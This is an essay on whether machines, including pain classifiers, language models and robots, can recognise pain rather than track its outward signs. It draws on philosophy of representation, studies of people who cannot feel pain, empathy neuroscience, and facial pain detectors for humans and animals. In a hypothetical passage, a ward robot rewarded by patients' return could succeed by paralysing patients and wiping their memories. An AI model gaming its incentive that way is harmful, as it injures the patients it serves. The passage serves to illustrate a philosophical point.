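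The labelling argument may also rest on a confusion between how a network was trained and what it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the "redescription fallacy". Suppose a network learns from pain scores given by twenty nurses, some strict and some generous, and its input includes the nurse's name. The easiest way to predict the scores might be to estimate the patient's pain and then adjust for the nurse. The network's output would be a prediction of a nurse's score, but one of its intermediate states could be about pain. Similarly, Williams describes a language model that might work out a country's real capital in order to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

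Williams suggests a way to test for such states. Experimenters would alter a network's internal states to match the facts more closely, then alter them to match patterns in text more closely, and see which change improved performance more on the task the network was trained for. If the facts are about capital cities, experimenters can look them up in an atlas, but for pain they would need a measure of what patients feel that was not just another label.

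### A stake in someone else's pain

Even if training gives a network's states functions, a sceptic may say those functions belong to its designers. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes the view that a machine's design completely determines its purpose, so that a Mars rover only extends the agency of the people who built it. This view fits trained networks poorly, because engineers choose the labels and the training method but don't usually choose what each internal state will do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) follows Shea in holding that learning and design, as well as evolution, can give states the functions they need to have content. Dretske thought an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, although it could not have it when first made.

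*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state means within a system that already uses it, but takes that organised use for granted. The main user of a pain classifier's output may be the nurse who reads the screen. If the classifier's state gets its content from the nurse's use of it, the recipe includes another person's thoughts after all.

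The machine might therefore need its own use for the state, and something to gain or lose by it. A ward robot that could recharge only while its patients were quiet would have a need of its own, but it would have reason to track noise rather than pain, like the monkey who only wants quiet.

We could give the robot a longer-term incentive by making its upkeep depend on patients' willingness to return. Someone who had lain paralysed and in agony would not come back, so the robot would gain by learning to detect silent pain, and no single sign at the bedside would explain its success. But it could do equally well by paralysing patients and then wiping their memories, because it has no incentive to prevent pain that doesn't affect whether they return.

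It may be unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard than people. Natural selection could favour concern for others only because of its effects on survival and reproduction, yet nurses care about patients who will remember nothing. Perhaps people acquire a general concept of pain in situations where pain has consequences, and can then apply it where pain has none. If a machine could do the same, its stake in those consequences would help to explain how it came to have states about pain, but would not limit what those states could be about.

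### Do a language model's words refer to pain?

Language models use the word "pain" fluently, and some have learned it only from text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps into a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. The octopus can use the word "coconut" convincingly, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

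Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who has only heard the name of the mathematician Peano can still ask who Peano was, because other people's use of the name connects it to him. If a language model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, and presumably its word "pain" refers to pain. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do, which a model without intentions can't do.

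Reynolds cites recent opposing work, including Pepp's argument that we should not look to intentions to explain what fixes a model's reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that the appeal to history makes reference too thin, as if it were only a line from the output back through the training data to a person and then to an object.

Even if the model's word "pain" refers to pain, the model may not recognise pain, because the word also refers to pain when it is printed in a hospital leaflet, which can't recognise anything. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that models produce meaningful language, but Freire and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify attributing mental states to them. To recognise that a patient is in pain, a model would need an internal state that represents the patient that way.

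*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common view that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be the training conditions. On this view, a network's states can have content fairly easily, but a pain classifier's states probably correlate most closely with the label during training.

Experiments also suggest that networks trained on text keep track of more than words. Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, the model's moves changed. Williams discusses another experiment, in which researchers pushed two language models' internal states away from the ones that matched a city's true location, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams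 points out that the researchers did not compare this with the effect of disrupting patterns of word use, so the models might still have been relying on those patterns.

Freire and colleagues accept that models can develop states that systematically track the world, but see no strong evidence of genuine intentionality. The Othello result doesn't transfer easily to pain. A list of moves determines where every piece is on the board, so the text contains everything the model needs to work out the position. But a description of pain doesn't determine what its author feels, because a patient, a malingerer and a novelist could all write the same sentence.

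## Must one have felt pain to recognise it in others?

A language model may have processed millions of descriptions of pain, but presumably neither it nor a classifier attached to a camera has ever felt pain. Some philosophers think this matters more than how a machine gets its labels because, in their view, a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it is to hurt someone.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues for this as part of a case about moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and to answer for what one does. She imagines "moral zombies", which give to charity, and sometimes betray or threaten people, just as humans do, but feel nothing. She regards today's algorithms as partial versions of these creatures. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

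1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an action would hurt someone.
2. Nobody can act for that reason without understanding what it means to inflict pain.
3. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

In support of premise 1, Véliz points out that nobody deserves praise for a good result that comes from luck. For premise 2, she describes a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the woman gave. She admits that she can't prove premise 4, any more than she can prove that rocks feel nothing, but she sees too little evidence that algorithms or rocks feel anything.

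Premise 3 is the one that matters for recognising pain. According to Véliz, when we think about hurting someone, we remember what pain feels like and may even flinch, which helps to hold us back. We need some experience of pleasure and pain, but not of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. That would explain why a machine without feelings wouldn't care whether a patient was in pain, but not why it couldn't know.

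Véliz also gives an example close to the objection about tracking. A programmer could tell a machine not to make people frown or cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but other exceptions would turn up, and the machine would still be following stand-ins. This is a good argument against fixed rules. It is less clear that the machine must have felt pain, because a learner that kept revising its cues, like the one on the ward of 100 patients, might discover many of the exceptions without ever having been hurt.

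A functionalist would reply that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz answers that we may never build a machine that fully matches human moral judgement, and that blaming machines would let the people who made them escape responsibility. The second answer is a good reason to keep blaming people, but it is irrelevant to what a machine can understand. A functionalist could also point out that companies have no feelings of their own, yet they seem to be moral agents because we hold them responsible for harm. Véliz could say that a company understands harm only through its employees, who have all felt pain.

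Psychopaths pose a different problem, because they can feel pain but seem unable to appreciate moral reasons. Véliz replies that feeling is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests that insensitivity to one's own pain might contribute to insensitivity to other people's.

### Knowing that it hurts and knowing what it is like

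"Understanding what it means to inflict pain" can mean knowing facts about pain or knowing what it is like. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone may know that a patient with one is in severe pain and badly wants it to stop, and that morphine will help, without knowing what a kidney stone feels like. Premise 3 is plausible if understanding pain means knowing what it is like, whether that consists of special information, as Jackson thought, or of abilities to remember and imagine the feeling, as Lewis thought.

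To recognise a patient's pain, the doctor need only represent the patient as being in pain. But the doctor has felt other pains, and so has some idea of what "severe pain" refers to. If someone had never felt any pain, we might wonder whether they could judge that a patient is in pain, or only that the patient is groaning and asking for morphine. Some people are almost in this position.

### People who cannot feel pain

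Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition that leaves people unable to feel physical pain from birth. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how well people with the condition judge pain in others. According to *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the study (Neurocritic, 2006), none of the twelve patients showed discomfort, grimaced or pulled away when researchers pricked, pinched and pressed them, or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

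The patients and a larger comparison group rated from 1 to 10 how painful imaginary situations would be, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from people's facial expressions and watched clips of real accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle. They could not see the injured person's face or hear any cries in the clips.

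The patients rated other people's pain in the imaginary situations no differently from the comparison group, and they judged faces very similarly. But they rated the accidents in the clips as significantly less painful, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting. Danziger and colleagues also measured emotional empathy, the tendency to be moved by what others feel. Pain ratings for both faces and accidents were strongly related to empathy among the patients, but not in the comparison group.

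The result for faces helps least in deciding between recognition and tracking, because a classifier could match it by responding to lowered brows. The questionnaire is more useful because it had separate versions about the person answering and about other people, so the patients had to consider what would hurt others but not themselves. Someone who can do that seems to have the thought that another person is in pain, even if they learned which situations are painful from what people told them. The results for the accident clips suggest that having felt pain makes people more accurate when others show no pain behaviour. With twelve patients, though, the study could easily have missed a small difference on the other tasks.

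These patients also complicate Véliz's point about psychopaths. They were far less sensitive to pain than a psychopath who merely tolerates it well, but their emotional empathy scores did not differ from other people's. Lacking physical pain is evidently not enough to make someone callous.

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of thirteen such patients and thirteen other people as they looked at images, including a finger caught in a pair of shears and a man's face twisted in pain (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). Two regions that respond when people are in pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded normally in the patients, although the team had expected a large difference between the groups.

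The groups did differ along the midline of the brain, in areas that help people take another person's emotional perspective. CNRS's *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009), a summary of the research, reports that more empathetic patients had stronger responses there, while in the comparison group empathy did not predict the response. Danziger told Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, that these patients' empathy is "far from automatic". They may be relating the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt.

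This possibility limits what we can learn about machines from these patients. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with one genetic form of the condition. They had a full range of emotions, including painful ones, could feel touch, itching and tickling, and recognised spicy food as "hot". So although such people may never have had a toothache, they can know what it is to feel bad and to want the feeling to stop. A machine that feels nothing could not draw on grief or fear to work out what a toothache might be like. A person who had never felt anything unpleasant would be a closer comparison, but neither study included one.

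Véliz therefore has to decide what "pain" covers in premise 3. If it means only physical pain, the premise appears to be false, because these patients seem to understand well enough what it means to hurt someone. If it includes grief and other suffering, the patients are not counterexamples. Véliz would probably prefer the broader reading, since she requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. But on that reading the premise is that one must have suffered in some way, and research on these patients can neither support nor refute that.

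### Does the brain use its own pain to understand other people's?

The patients' brain scans surprised researchers because an influential theory holds that we understand other people's pain by simulating it with our own pain system. The best-known evidence is Singer and colleagues' *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). HealthDay's *Empathy Not Just an Idea* describes how they tested sixteen couples. Each woman lay in a scanner with her partner beside it, and electrodes on their right hands gave one or the other a brief shock. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded both when the woman received a painful shock and when a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one. Areas that process the location and physical quality of a pain responded only to her own. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves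 the unpleasantness of pain but not its sensory details.

However, a brain region can respond to two things for different reasons. Krishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, point out that the regions Singer's team identified are among the most commonly active in brain imaging studies of every kind, including many unrelated to pain. Both regions might simply be responding to something important or upsetting.

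Krishnan's team therefore looked for patterns of activity across the whole brain that rose and fell with the intensity of pain. They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers, and also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries were their own. An existing pattern for felt pain distinguished the strongest heat from the weakest in every volunteer, but it did not rise with the pain in the pictures. A new pattern, derived from responses to the pictures, rose with the pictured pain but not with the heat.

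The pattern for pictured pain involved regions that are active when people think about what others believe or want. Krishnan and colleagues concluded that we understand another's pain by representing that person's mental state, not by reusing the system that registers our own pain. If so, people normally recognise pain by mind-reading. But those regions may also be active for many other reasons, a doubt the team raised about the insula. The team also acknowledged that their method might not be the best for finding patterns shared by the two kinds of pain.

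Later studies suggest that the answer varies from person to person. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, applied the felt-pain pattern to scans of 175 people looking at pictures of hands and feet. In two of the three groups, the pattern responded more strongly to painful scenes than to painless ones. The effect was clearest in people who say they feel pain when they see someone hurt. The article also describes an alternative pattern that other researchers had trained on pictures of injured limbs and pained faces. According to the article, that pattern could distinguish different levels of painful heat.

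As many as a quarter of people report feeling pain when they see someone else in pain, according to Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*. In the study, cues indicated to volunteers in a scanner whether they or the experimenter would get a shock, though the experimenter's shocks were faked. A computer analysing brain activity was less accurate at identifying whose shock it was in volunteers who feel others' pain.

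Some researchers have altered how much pain people feel to see whether their response to others' pain changes too. Rütgen and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, found that a placebo painkiller can also reduce empathy for pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a similar effect from hypnosis. But the connection doesn't seem as specific as a detailed simulation would require. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a placebo gel dulled pain in the right hands of 45 volunteers, but they showed no less empathy for pain in other people's right hands than for pain in other people's left hands.

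These experiments concern how most people respond to others' pain, so they don't rule out other ways of recognising it. The patients who cannot feel physical pain appear to use a different method, perhaps because their brains developed differently. A machine might recognise pain in yet another way.

### Catching pain and recognising it

Even if an observer's own pain system responds to someone else's injury, the response may not be about the other person. Jacob (2015), in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, discusses an experiment in which people watched a needle go deep into a stranger's right hand, and the muscle activity in their own right hands changed. Jacob thinks they were preparing for pain in their own hands, not thinking about the stranger's. He calls this contagious pain and compares it to the spread of fear through a panicking crowd.

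Jacob's example of empathy is someone who sees that he has twisted his ankle and shares his pain to some extent. For this to count as empathetic pain, he argues, it must meet five conditions:

- The observer's experience resembles the other person's pain.
- The other person's pain causes it.
- It shares the unpleasantness of that pain.
- The observer ascribes pain to the other person.
- The observer cares about the other person.

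Empathetic pain therefore differs from contagion, from sympathy, and from simply judging that someone is in pain. Feeling sorry for someone with a twisted ankle is sympathy, and it need not feel anything like having a twisted ankle.

| Response to another's pain | Must it feel like pain? | Must it ascribe pain to the other? | Must it involve caring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Yes | No | No |
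| Empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bare attribution | No | Yes | No |

Recognising pain requires only what is in the third column. Jacob accepts that someone can ascribe pain to another person without sharing it or caring about it. He also cites evidence that doctors' brains respond less than other people's to the sight of pain, and presumably doctors still know when their patients are hurting. A machine without feelings could not have empathy in Jacob's sense, but that is no reason to think it couldn't recognise pain.

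It is puzzling how an unpleasant feeling could lead anyone to believe that someone else is in pain. Jacob tentatively suggests that the feeling makes us expect a pain somewhere in our own bodies, and when we find none, we explain the feeling by the other person's pain. This seems to require that we can already think of the other person as having pains, so sharing a pain could prompt the thought that they are in pain but could not be its whole source.

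Jacob describes an experiment that separates what would hurt the observer from what hurts the other person. Researchers told volunteers about unusual patients who feel pain when someone touches them softly but not when they have surgery. The volunteers' brains then showed the response associated with unpleasantness when a cotton swab touched a patient's hand, but not when a needle went into it. If the volunteers had been relying only on what would hurt them, the needle should have produced the larger response. Researchers could give a machine a similar test, whether or not it felt pain itself.

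### Building a machine that hurts

Some researchers hope that robots will understand others' pain by first having their own. In 2019 the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed giving robots a nervous system for pain. A robot would first learn from its own injuries and later share the pain of others, using an artificial version of mirror neurons. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both to doing something and to seeing someone else do it. Asada suggested that empathy and eventually morality could develop this way.

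Jacob's account points to a difficulty with this plan. A robot that drew back its own arm whenever it saw a needle enter a patient's arm would show a kind of contagion, but it might only be protecting itself. To recognise the patient's pain, it would also have to represent the patient as the one in pain.

The plan also requires a way of deciding which of the robot's states are pains. The philosopher Simon van Rysewyk proposed in 2014 that a robot's pain is whichever state of its circuits plays the role of pain in that robot. He cited an experiment on robots controlled by small neural networks, in which those with an additional "emotion circuit" tended to avoid moving when damaged and did better than those without it. Pain also makes people rest an injured body. But a car that limits its speed when the engine overheats does something similar, so a defender of this view has to explain how much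 of pain's role a state must play to count as pain.

In "Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain" (1978), Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could give engineers a consistent specification of pain, because our ordinary beliefs about it conflict. We tend to think that people cannot be wrong about whether they are in pain, and that pain is by its nature something we mind. Yet some patients on morphine say that they are still in pain but no longer mind it. Either they are right, and pain is not always something we mind, or they are wrong about their own pain. No state of a computer or a brain could satisfy both beliefs, so Dennett did not conclude that brains are special. He thought that a good scientific theory of pain might one day change our ordinary beliefs, and that engineers could in principle build a robot that fitted the theory.

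Mandik's *Robot Pain* sets out one argument for robot pain and one against. The argument against adapts Searle's Chinese room. In it, Searle has been numbed so that he cannot feel pain, and he memorises a program for acting as if he were in pain. When he sees someone poke him, he follows the program and acts convincingly.

1. If robots can feel pain, there is some program that would put anyone who ran it in pain, simply by running it.
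2. Searle could run any program without its seeming to him that he was in pain.
3. If it doesn't seem to someone that they are in pain, they are not in pain.
4. So Searle could run any program without thereby being in pain.
5. Therefore robots cannot feel pain.

The argument in favour starts from a series of imagined operations on someone who is in pain. In each, surgeons replace one nerve cell with a chip that affects the neighbouring cells just as the original did. By the end, the person has become a robot with the same causal organisation as before.

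1. If something with the same causal organisation as a being in pain would thereby be in pain, robots can feel pain.
2. Surgeons could replace all your nerve cells in this way without its ever ceasing to seem to you that you were in pain.
3. If it seems to someone that they are in pain, they are in pain.
4. So something with the same causal organisation as you would be in pain when you were.
5. Therefore robots can feel pain.

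Mandik focuses on the third premise of each argument, which is that every pain seems like pain to the person who has it in the first argument, and that whatever seems like pain is pain in the second. Mandik suggests we can reject the first claim and accept the second if we adopt David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness. On this theory, a pain is conscious only when the person has a thought about being in pain, so a person can have a pain they don't notice. If someone has the thought without any underlying pain, Rosenthal still counts them as consciously in pain.

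This gives Mandik a reason to prefer the argument for robot pain, but not a strong one. If pain is by definition an experience, as IASP holds, it is hard to make sense of a pain that nobody experiences, and the first argument's third premise looks more plausible. The second argument's second premise is also doubtful. After the last operation, the patient would still say "It hurts", because the chips preserve everything that leads to speech, but the two sides disagree about whether it would still seem to the patient that it hurt. Even if the argument works, it applies only to robots that copy a human nervous system, which is far more than a damage sensor and an emotion circuit.

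### The regress

Suppose an engineer gives a ward robot an artificial pain circuit so that it will recognise pain in patients. The engineer needs to know that the circuit produces pain and not just a damage signal, but can observe only the robot's behaviour and wiring. Mandik points out that if we could shrink ourselves and travel through a brain, we would still be looking at it from the outside. The engineer must therefore distinguish pain from its outward signs, which is the problem the circuit was supposed to help the robot solve. Using a second robot to check the first would raise the same question about the second.

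Because of this regress, installing a pain circuit in the robot wouldn't settle whether it recognises pain. We would be no surer that the circuit produces pain than that the robot recognises it. The regress doesn't show that the robot feels nothing, however. If van Rysewyk is right, it could be in pain even if nobody knew.

Even if the circuit does produce pain, the robot still has to apply what it has learned to patients, so it faces Wittgenstein's question of how to think of a pain that it doesn't feel. It also has a practical difficulty that children don't have. A child who cries when hurt can notice that other hurt children cry too, but the robot's pain might show as a withdrawn arm and a warning light, neither of which looks much like a lowered brow. To connect its own state with a patient's face, the robot would have to learn from patients which expressions go with pain, just as a robot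 without the circuit would. Even then, like the chimpanzees in Michael Roche's argument, it might use its own experience only to predict behaviour.

The circuit might still make the robot more accurate. Danziger's patients underestimated pain when they saw an accident but no reaction to it, and a robot with pains of its own might do better. But this would work only if the same things hurt the robot and the patient. A robot whose circuit responded to bent joints and low battery voltage could learn little about burns or kidney stones from its own pains. Its pains would have to resemble human ones quite closely, and the engineer would then have to hurt the robot to teach it. Mandik thinks it plausible that we ought not to inflict avoidable pain on robots.

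## What do automatic pain detectors respond to?

Working pain detectors learn from recordings of people and animals and have no pain circuits of their own. What they respond to therefore depends on what the recordings contain and on who decided which recordings show pain.

*Going Deeper than Tracking* (Broomé, Feighelstein and colleagues, 2022) surveys research that tries to go beyond tracking animals' movements and posture and recognise internal states such as pain and emotion. A system built to do this may still only track pain behaviour, because a program can sort postures into "pain" and "no pain" without representing anything beyond the postures.

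### From video to a score

A typical facial detector works in three stages. One program finds the face in each frame of a video and places points on it, for example along the brows and at the corners of the eyes. A second estimates which facial muscles are contracting and how strongly. A third turns those estimates into a pain score or a verdict. The University of Virginia software that Cole describes roughly follows this sequence. Some newer systems skip the second stage and learn directly from the pixels.

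The second stage usually relies on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed for describing expressions. It breaks an expression down into "action units", each roughly the movement of one muscle or group of muscles, such as lowering the brow or tightening the eyelids. Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, call this system the gold standard for analysing expressions of pain, but coding video by hand takes far too long for a busy ward.

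Software has been able to do some of this coding for decades. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (2021) describes an early system by Marian Bartlett and colleagues, which learned from images of 20 people and classified six upper-face movements with 92 per cent accuracy. Spontaneous expressions of pain are harder to code. When Lautenbacher's team compared commercial software with human coders on videos of 40 adults exposed to painful heat, agreement was poor to moderate, and worse for older faces than younger ones. A detector can therefore make errors in coding the face before it estimates pain.

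### What counts as the right answer?

The third program needs examples that someone has already marked as showing pain or not. *Objective Measurement of Musculoskeletal Pain* (2025) reports that researchers have not yet established a single definitive objective measure of pain, so they have to use something else as the ground truth.

One widely used collection, the UNBC-McMaster archive, contains videos of people with shoulder pain moving their arms. Researchers often train on a score that comes from the face itself. Kenneth Prkachin, who also worked on the study of people who cannot feel pain, devised it with Patricia Solomon:

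score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening, whichever is stronger) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising, whichever is stronger) + eye closure

Coders mark eye closure as 0 or 1 and rate each of the other movements from 0 to 5, so a frame can score from 0 to 16. An actor might lower his brow at strength 4, tighten his eyelids at 3, raise his cheeks at 2 and raise his upper lip at 2, with his eyes open and his nose unwrinkled. He would score 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 9. A paralysed patient in severe pain would score 0, or 1 if her eyes were shut.

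Both scores are correct, because the formula measures facial movements. A network that predicted the formula's scores perfectly would have learned to measure those movements too, which makes this the clearest case for the labelling argument. But the archive also includes pain ratings from patients and observers, and researchers can train on those instead.

The BioVid database labels each stretch of video by the strength of a stimulus, the temperature to which experimenters heated the volunteer's arm. The experimenters chose four temperatures for each volunteer, between the point where that person said the heat began to hurt and the point where they could bear no more. So the labels depend partly on self-report, even though they look like readings from a machine.

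The remaining options are observers' scores, such as those hospital staff gave the patients in Cui and colleagues' study, and the patient's clinical condition. Researchers who work with animals often use clinical condition. They film an animal before and after surgery and label the later video "pain". The animal can't confirm this, so they have to assume that it was comfortable before the operation and in pain afterwards.

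### Real and faked pain

In 2014 Bartlett and colleagues published the best-known evidence that software can detect something in a pained face that people miss. They filmed volunteers in real pain from very cold water and also faking pain. People who watched the videos did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Training raised their accuracy to 55 per cent, while the software reached 85 per cent. The most useful feature was mouth movement. People opened their mouths in a more regular pattern when they were faking than when they were really in pain.

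The review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (2026) gives the same two accuracy figures for trained observers and software. It also describes a similar experiment with 26 volunteers, in which software scored 88 per cent and people scored 49 per cent. Chance is about 50 per cent in these experiments, so the human results are very poor.

In *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023) looked for differences between real and faked pain outside the laboratory. They studied 300 Syrian children aged six to nine who were having a dental injection, and afterwards asked them to mimic what they had felt. Particular facial movements went with particular levels of pain, but the researchers were partly comparing one description of the face with another, because an observer had rated the pain using a scale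 that includes the child's face and crying.

It's tempting to conclude from the 2014 experiment that the software recognised pain and the people didn't. However, the brain controls deliberate and spontaneous expressions through partly separate pathways, and Bartlett's team thought this was why the movements differed. The software may therefore have learned to tell deliberate grimaces from spontaneous ones. Whether a grimace is deliberate and whether the person is in pain are different questions, as four imaginary people show:

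| | Spontaneous grimace | Deliberate grimace |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | Someone who has just burned a hand | Someone with a burned hand who exaggerates to get a nurse's attention |
| Not in pain | Someone who has just swallowed something bitter | An actor |

The experiment compared only people like the first and the last. A system that detects pain would group the two people with burned hands together. A system that detects deliberate movement would group the exaggerating patient with the actor, and might lead the nurse to believe that a badly burned person was faking. Either system could have scored 85 per cent, because the experiment left out the two cases that they would classify differently.

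Someone who wrongly thinks an actor is in pain is still thinking about pain, so the people's failure doesn't show that they were only tracking faces, either. They also had only the videos, whereas an observer on a ward can ask questions, read the chart and wait to see what happens.

Software has also outperformed people who had much more information. Faunalytics' *AI Can Detect Cow Pain Better Than Humans* describes a study in which anaesthetists assessed bulls in person, so they could see how the animals moved and behaved as well as their faces. They were right 88 per cent of the time with a general pain scale and 81 per cent with a scale for facial expressions. The software did better using only images of the bulls' faces. The comparison was a little unfair to the anaesthetists, who had no training in the facial scale, but it suggests that a bull's face contains information that people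 don't use, or don't use well.

### A horse's ears and eyes

A detector can get the right answer from the wrong cue. If every horse in pain were filmed in the same stall, a program could learn to recognise the stall rather than signs of pain. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news outlet, reports that explanations of some earlier horse-pain systems sometimes highlighted the background instead of the horse.

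Marcelo Feighelstein and colleagues designed SHIC-XE, described in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, to help researchers check for this. Engineers usually check what an image classifier relies on by making a heat map, which shows the parts of the picture that most affected its answer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli researchers develop AI that can detect hidden pain in horses*, heat maps flicker when the horse or the camera moves and can't usefully be combined over a whole video. SHIC-XE solves this by matching each pixel to a point on a fixed three-dimensional model of a horse's face. If the classifier relies on the left ear in one frame and again two seconds later, after the horse has turned its head, both results are recorded at the same spot on the model.

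The researchers tested the system on three groups of horses. Young Journalists Club gives the group sizes and the F1 scores, which take account of both missed cases and false alarms:

| Horses | Source of pain | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Routine surgery, with video from before and after | 0.67 |
| 6 | Joint inflammation that researchers had induced | 0.80 |
| 11 | A device attached to the upper lip | 0.70 |

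F1 is twice the number of correct "pain" verdicts, divided by that same doubled number plus the false alarms and the misses. The original detector on the ward of 100 patients had 36 correct verdicts, six false alarms and four misses, so its F1 score is 72/82, or about 0.88. Infobae's *Desarrollaron una IA que puede leer el dolor en el rostro* (2026) wrongly presents the horse scores as percentages of correct answers. The difference matters for the lowest score, 0.67, because a program that answered "pain" every time would get the same F1 score if half the videos showed pain. (Some researchers average the F1 scores for "pain" and "no pain", which would give that program only 0.33.) So it's hard to tell from 0.67 alone how much the classifier has learned.

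Veterinarians had scored 114 images from the surgery group on the Horse Grimace Scale, which rates signs of pain in six parts of the face. The researchers checked whether the classifier relied more on a part when the veterinarians saw more signs of pain there. It did for the ears and, to a lesser extent, the cheek muscles. The researchers found no significant relationship for the mouth, the nostrils or the area above the eyes. The classifier relied less on the eyes when the veterinarians saw more signs of pain around them. It also relied heavily on parts of the face that the scale doesn't cover.

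In a press release quoted by Infobae, Feighelstein said the study showed that the model concentrated on the anatomically relevant regions. That description fits the ears and cheeks but not the eyes. The researchers suggest that the model might be detecting changes in facial texture too fine for people to score. It might also have learned patterns unrelated to pain, and the study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

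The classifier may have used the eyes sensibly despite the negative result. A relaxed, open eye is evidence that a horse is comfortable. A classifier that used the eyes mainly to rule out pain would rely on them most in horses with no tension there, which would produce a negative relationship. A heat map shows which region affected the answer, but not what the classifier detected there or whether it made an answer of "pain" more or less likely.

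Agreement about the ears is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A horse's ears might move because it is in pain, frightened or still groggy from an anaesthetic, and all of these could differ before and after surgery. In the third group, the device or its effect on the lip might be visible in the video. Researchers could learn more by editing the ears of a horse in pain to look relaxed and checking whether the detector's output changed, then doing the same with the background.

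Other studies find that classifiers rely on different parts of the face. *A segment based framework for explainability in animal affective computing* (2025) tested classifiers for pain in cats and horses and for emotion in dogs, and found that the eye area mattered most in all three. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* (2026) reports that the nose and mouth contribute a lot to decisions about cats. It also reports that classifiers given measurements between points on a cat's face were right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for those given the whole image. Perhaps several parts of the face contain enough information for a classifier to do fairly well. Two classifiers could then agree about nearly every cat while using different cues, and we would only find out when one of the cues stopped working.

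### A cuff, a webcam and a heartbeat

Torres and Elsayed (2026), in *Facial micro-movements as a proxy of increasingly erratic heart rate variability*, studied facial movements much smaller than a grimace. They recruited 45 healthy, college-age adults at Rutgers University. The volunteers sat still, joined up numbers and letters on paper, pointed at a target and fitted pegs into holes. They did each task first without pain, then with a blood-pressure cuff on the arm they were not using, inflated to 200 millimetres of mercury, which is enough to hurt.

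A webcam filmed each face at 30 frames a second, and software tracked 68 points on it. Torres and Elsayed picked out the peaks in the speed of these points. To make different faces comparable, they divided each peak by the sum of the peak and the average speed around it, so a peak of 6 with a surrounding average of 4 becomes 0.6. They described the peaks with a gamma distribution, which has a shape parameter *a* and a scale parameter *b*. Its mean is *ab* and its variance is *ab*², so the variance divided by the mean is *b*. They used *b* to measure how noisy the movements were, and did the same for the intervals between heartbeats.

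Twenty-one of the volunteers had their face and heart recorded at the same time. In those whose heartbeat became noisier under the cuff, the movements around the eyes and brow tended to become noisier too. The relationship was closer in tasks that relied on touch (an R² of 0.84, meaning a straight line accounted for 84 per cent of the variation) than in tasks that demanded more memory and thought (0.77). Recordings of the heart and face from the previous sixth of a second also helped predict the current movement around the eyes.

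This is evidence that a cheap camera can detect a change in the body that nobody would notice by looking. It's weaker evidence that the camera detects pain, because the painful condition always came after the painless one, and volunteers wore an inflated cuff only in the painful one. Some of the changes might therefore come from pressure, annoyance or growing tired of the pegs. A cuff tight enough to irritate but not hurt would have been a useful comparison.

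Torres and Elsayed regard self-reports as too coarse to show how pain varies from person to person, and suggest that heart measurements could serve as the ground truth for facial video. But a detector trained that way would learn to detect an erratic heartbeat, which fear can also cause. If a volunteer with a steady heartbeat said that the cuff was agony, the training would follow the heart measurement and disregard the report. IASP defines pain as an experience, so it is hard to see why the measurement should override what the volunteer says.

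Studying individual differences is still valuable because people vary a great deal in how they react to the same cuff. A detector calibrated to how one person's face usually moves could detect a change that would mean nothing in someone else.

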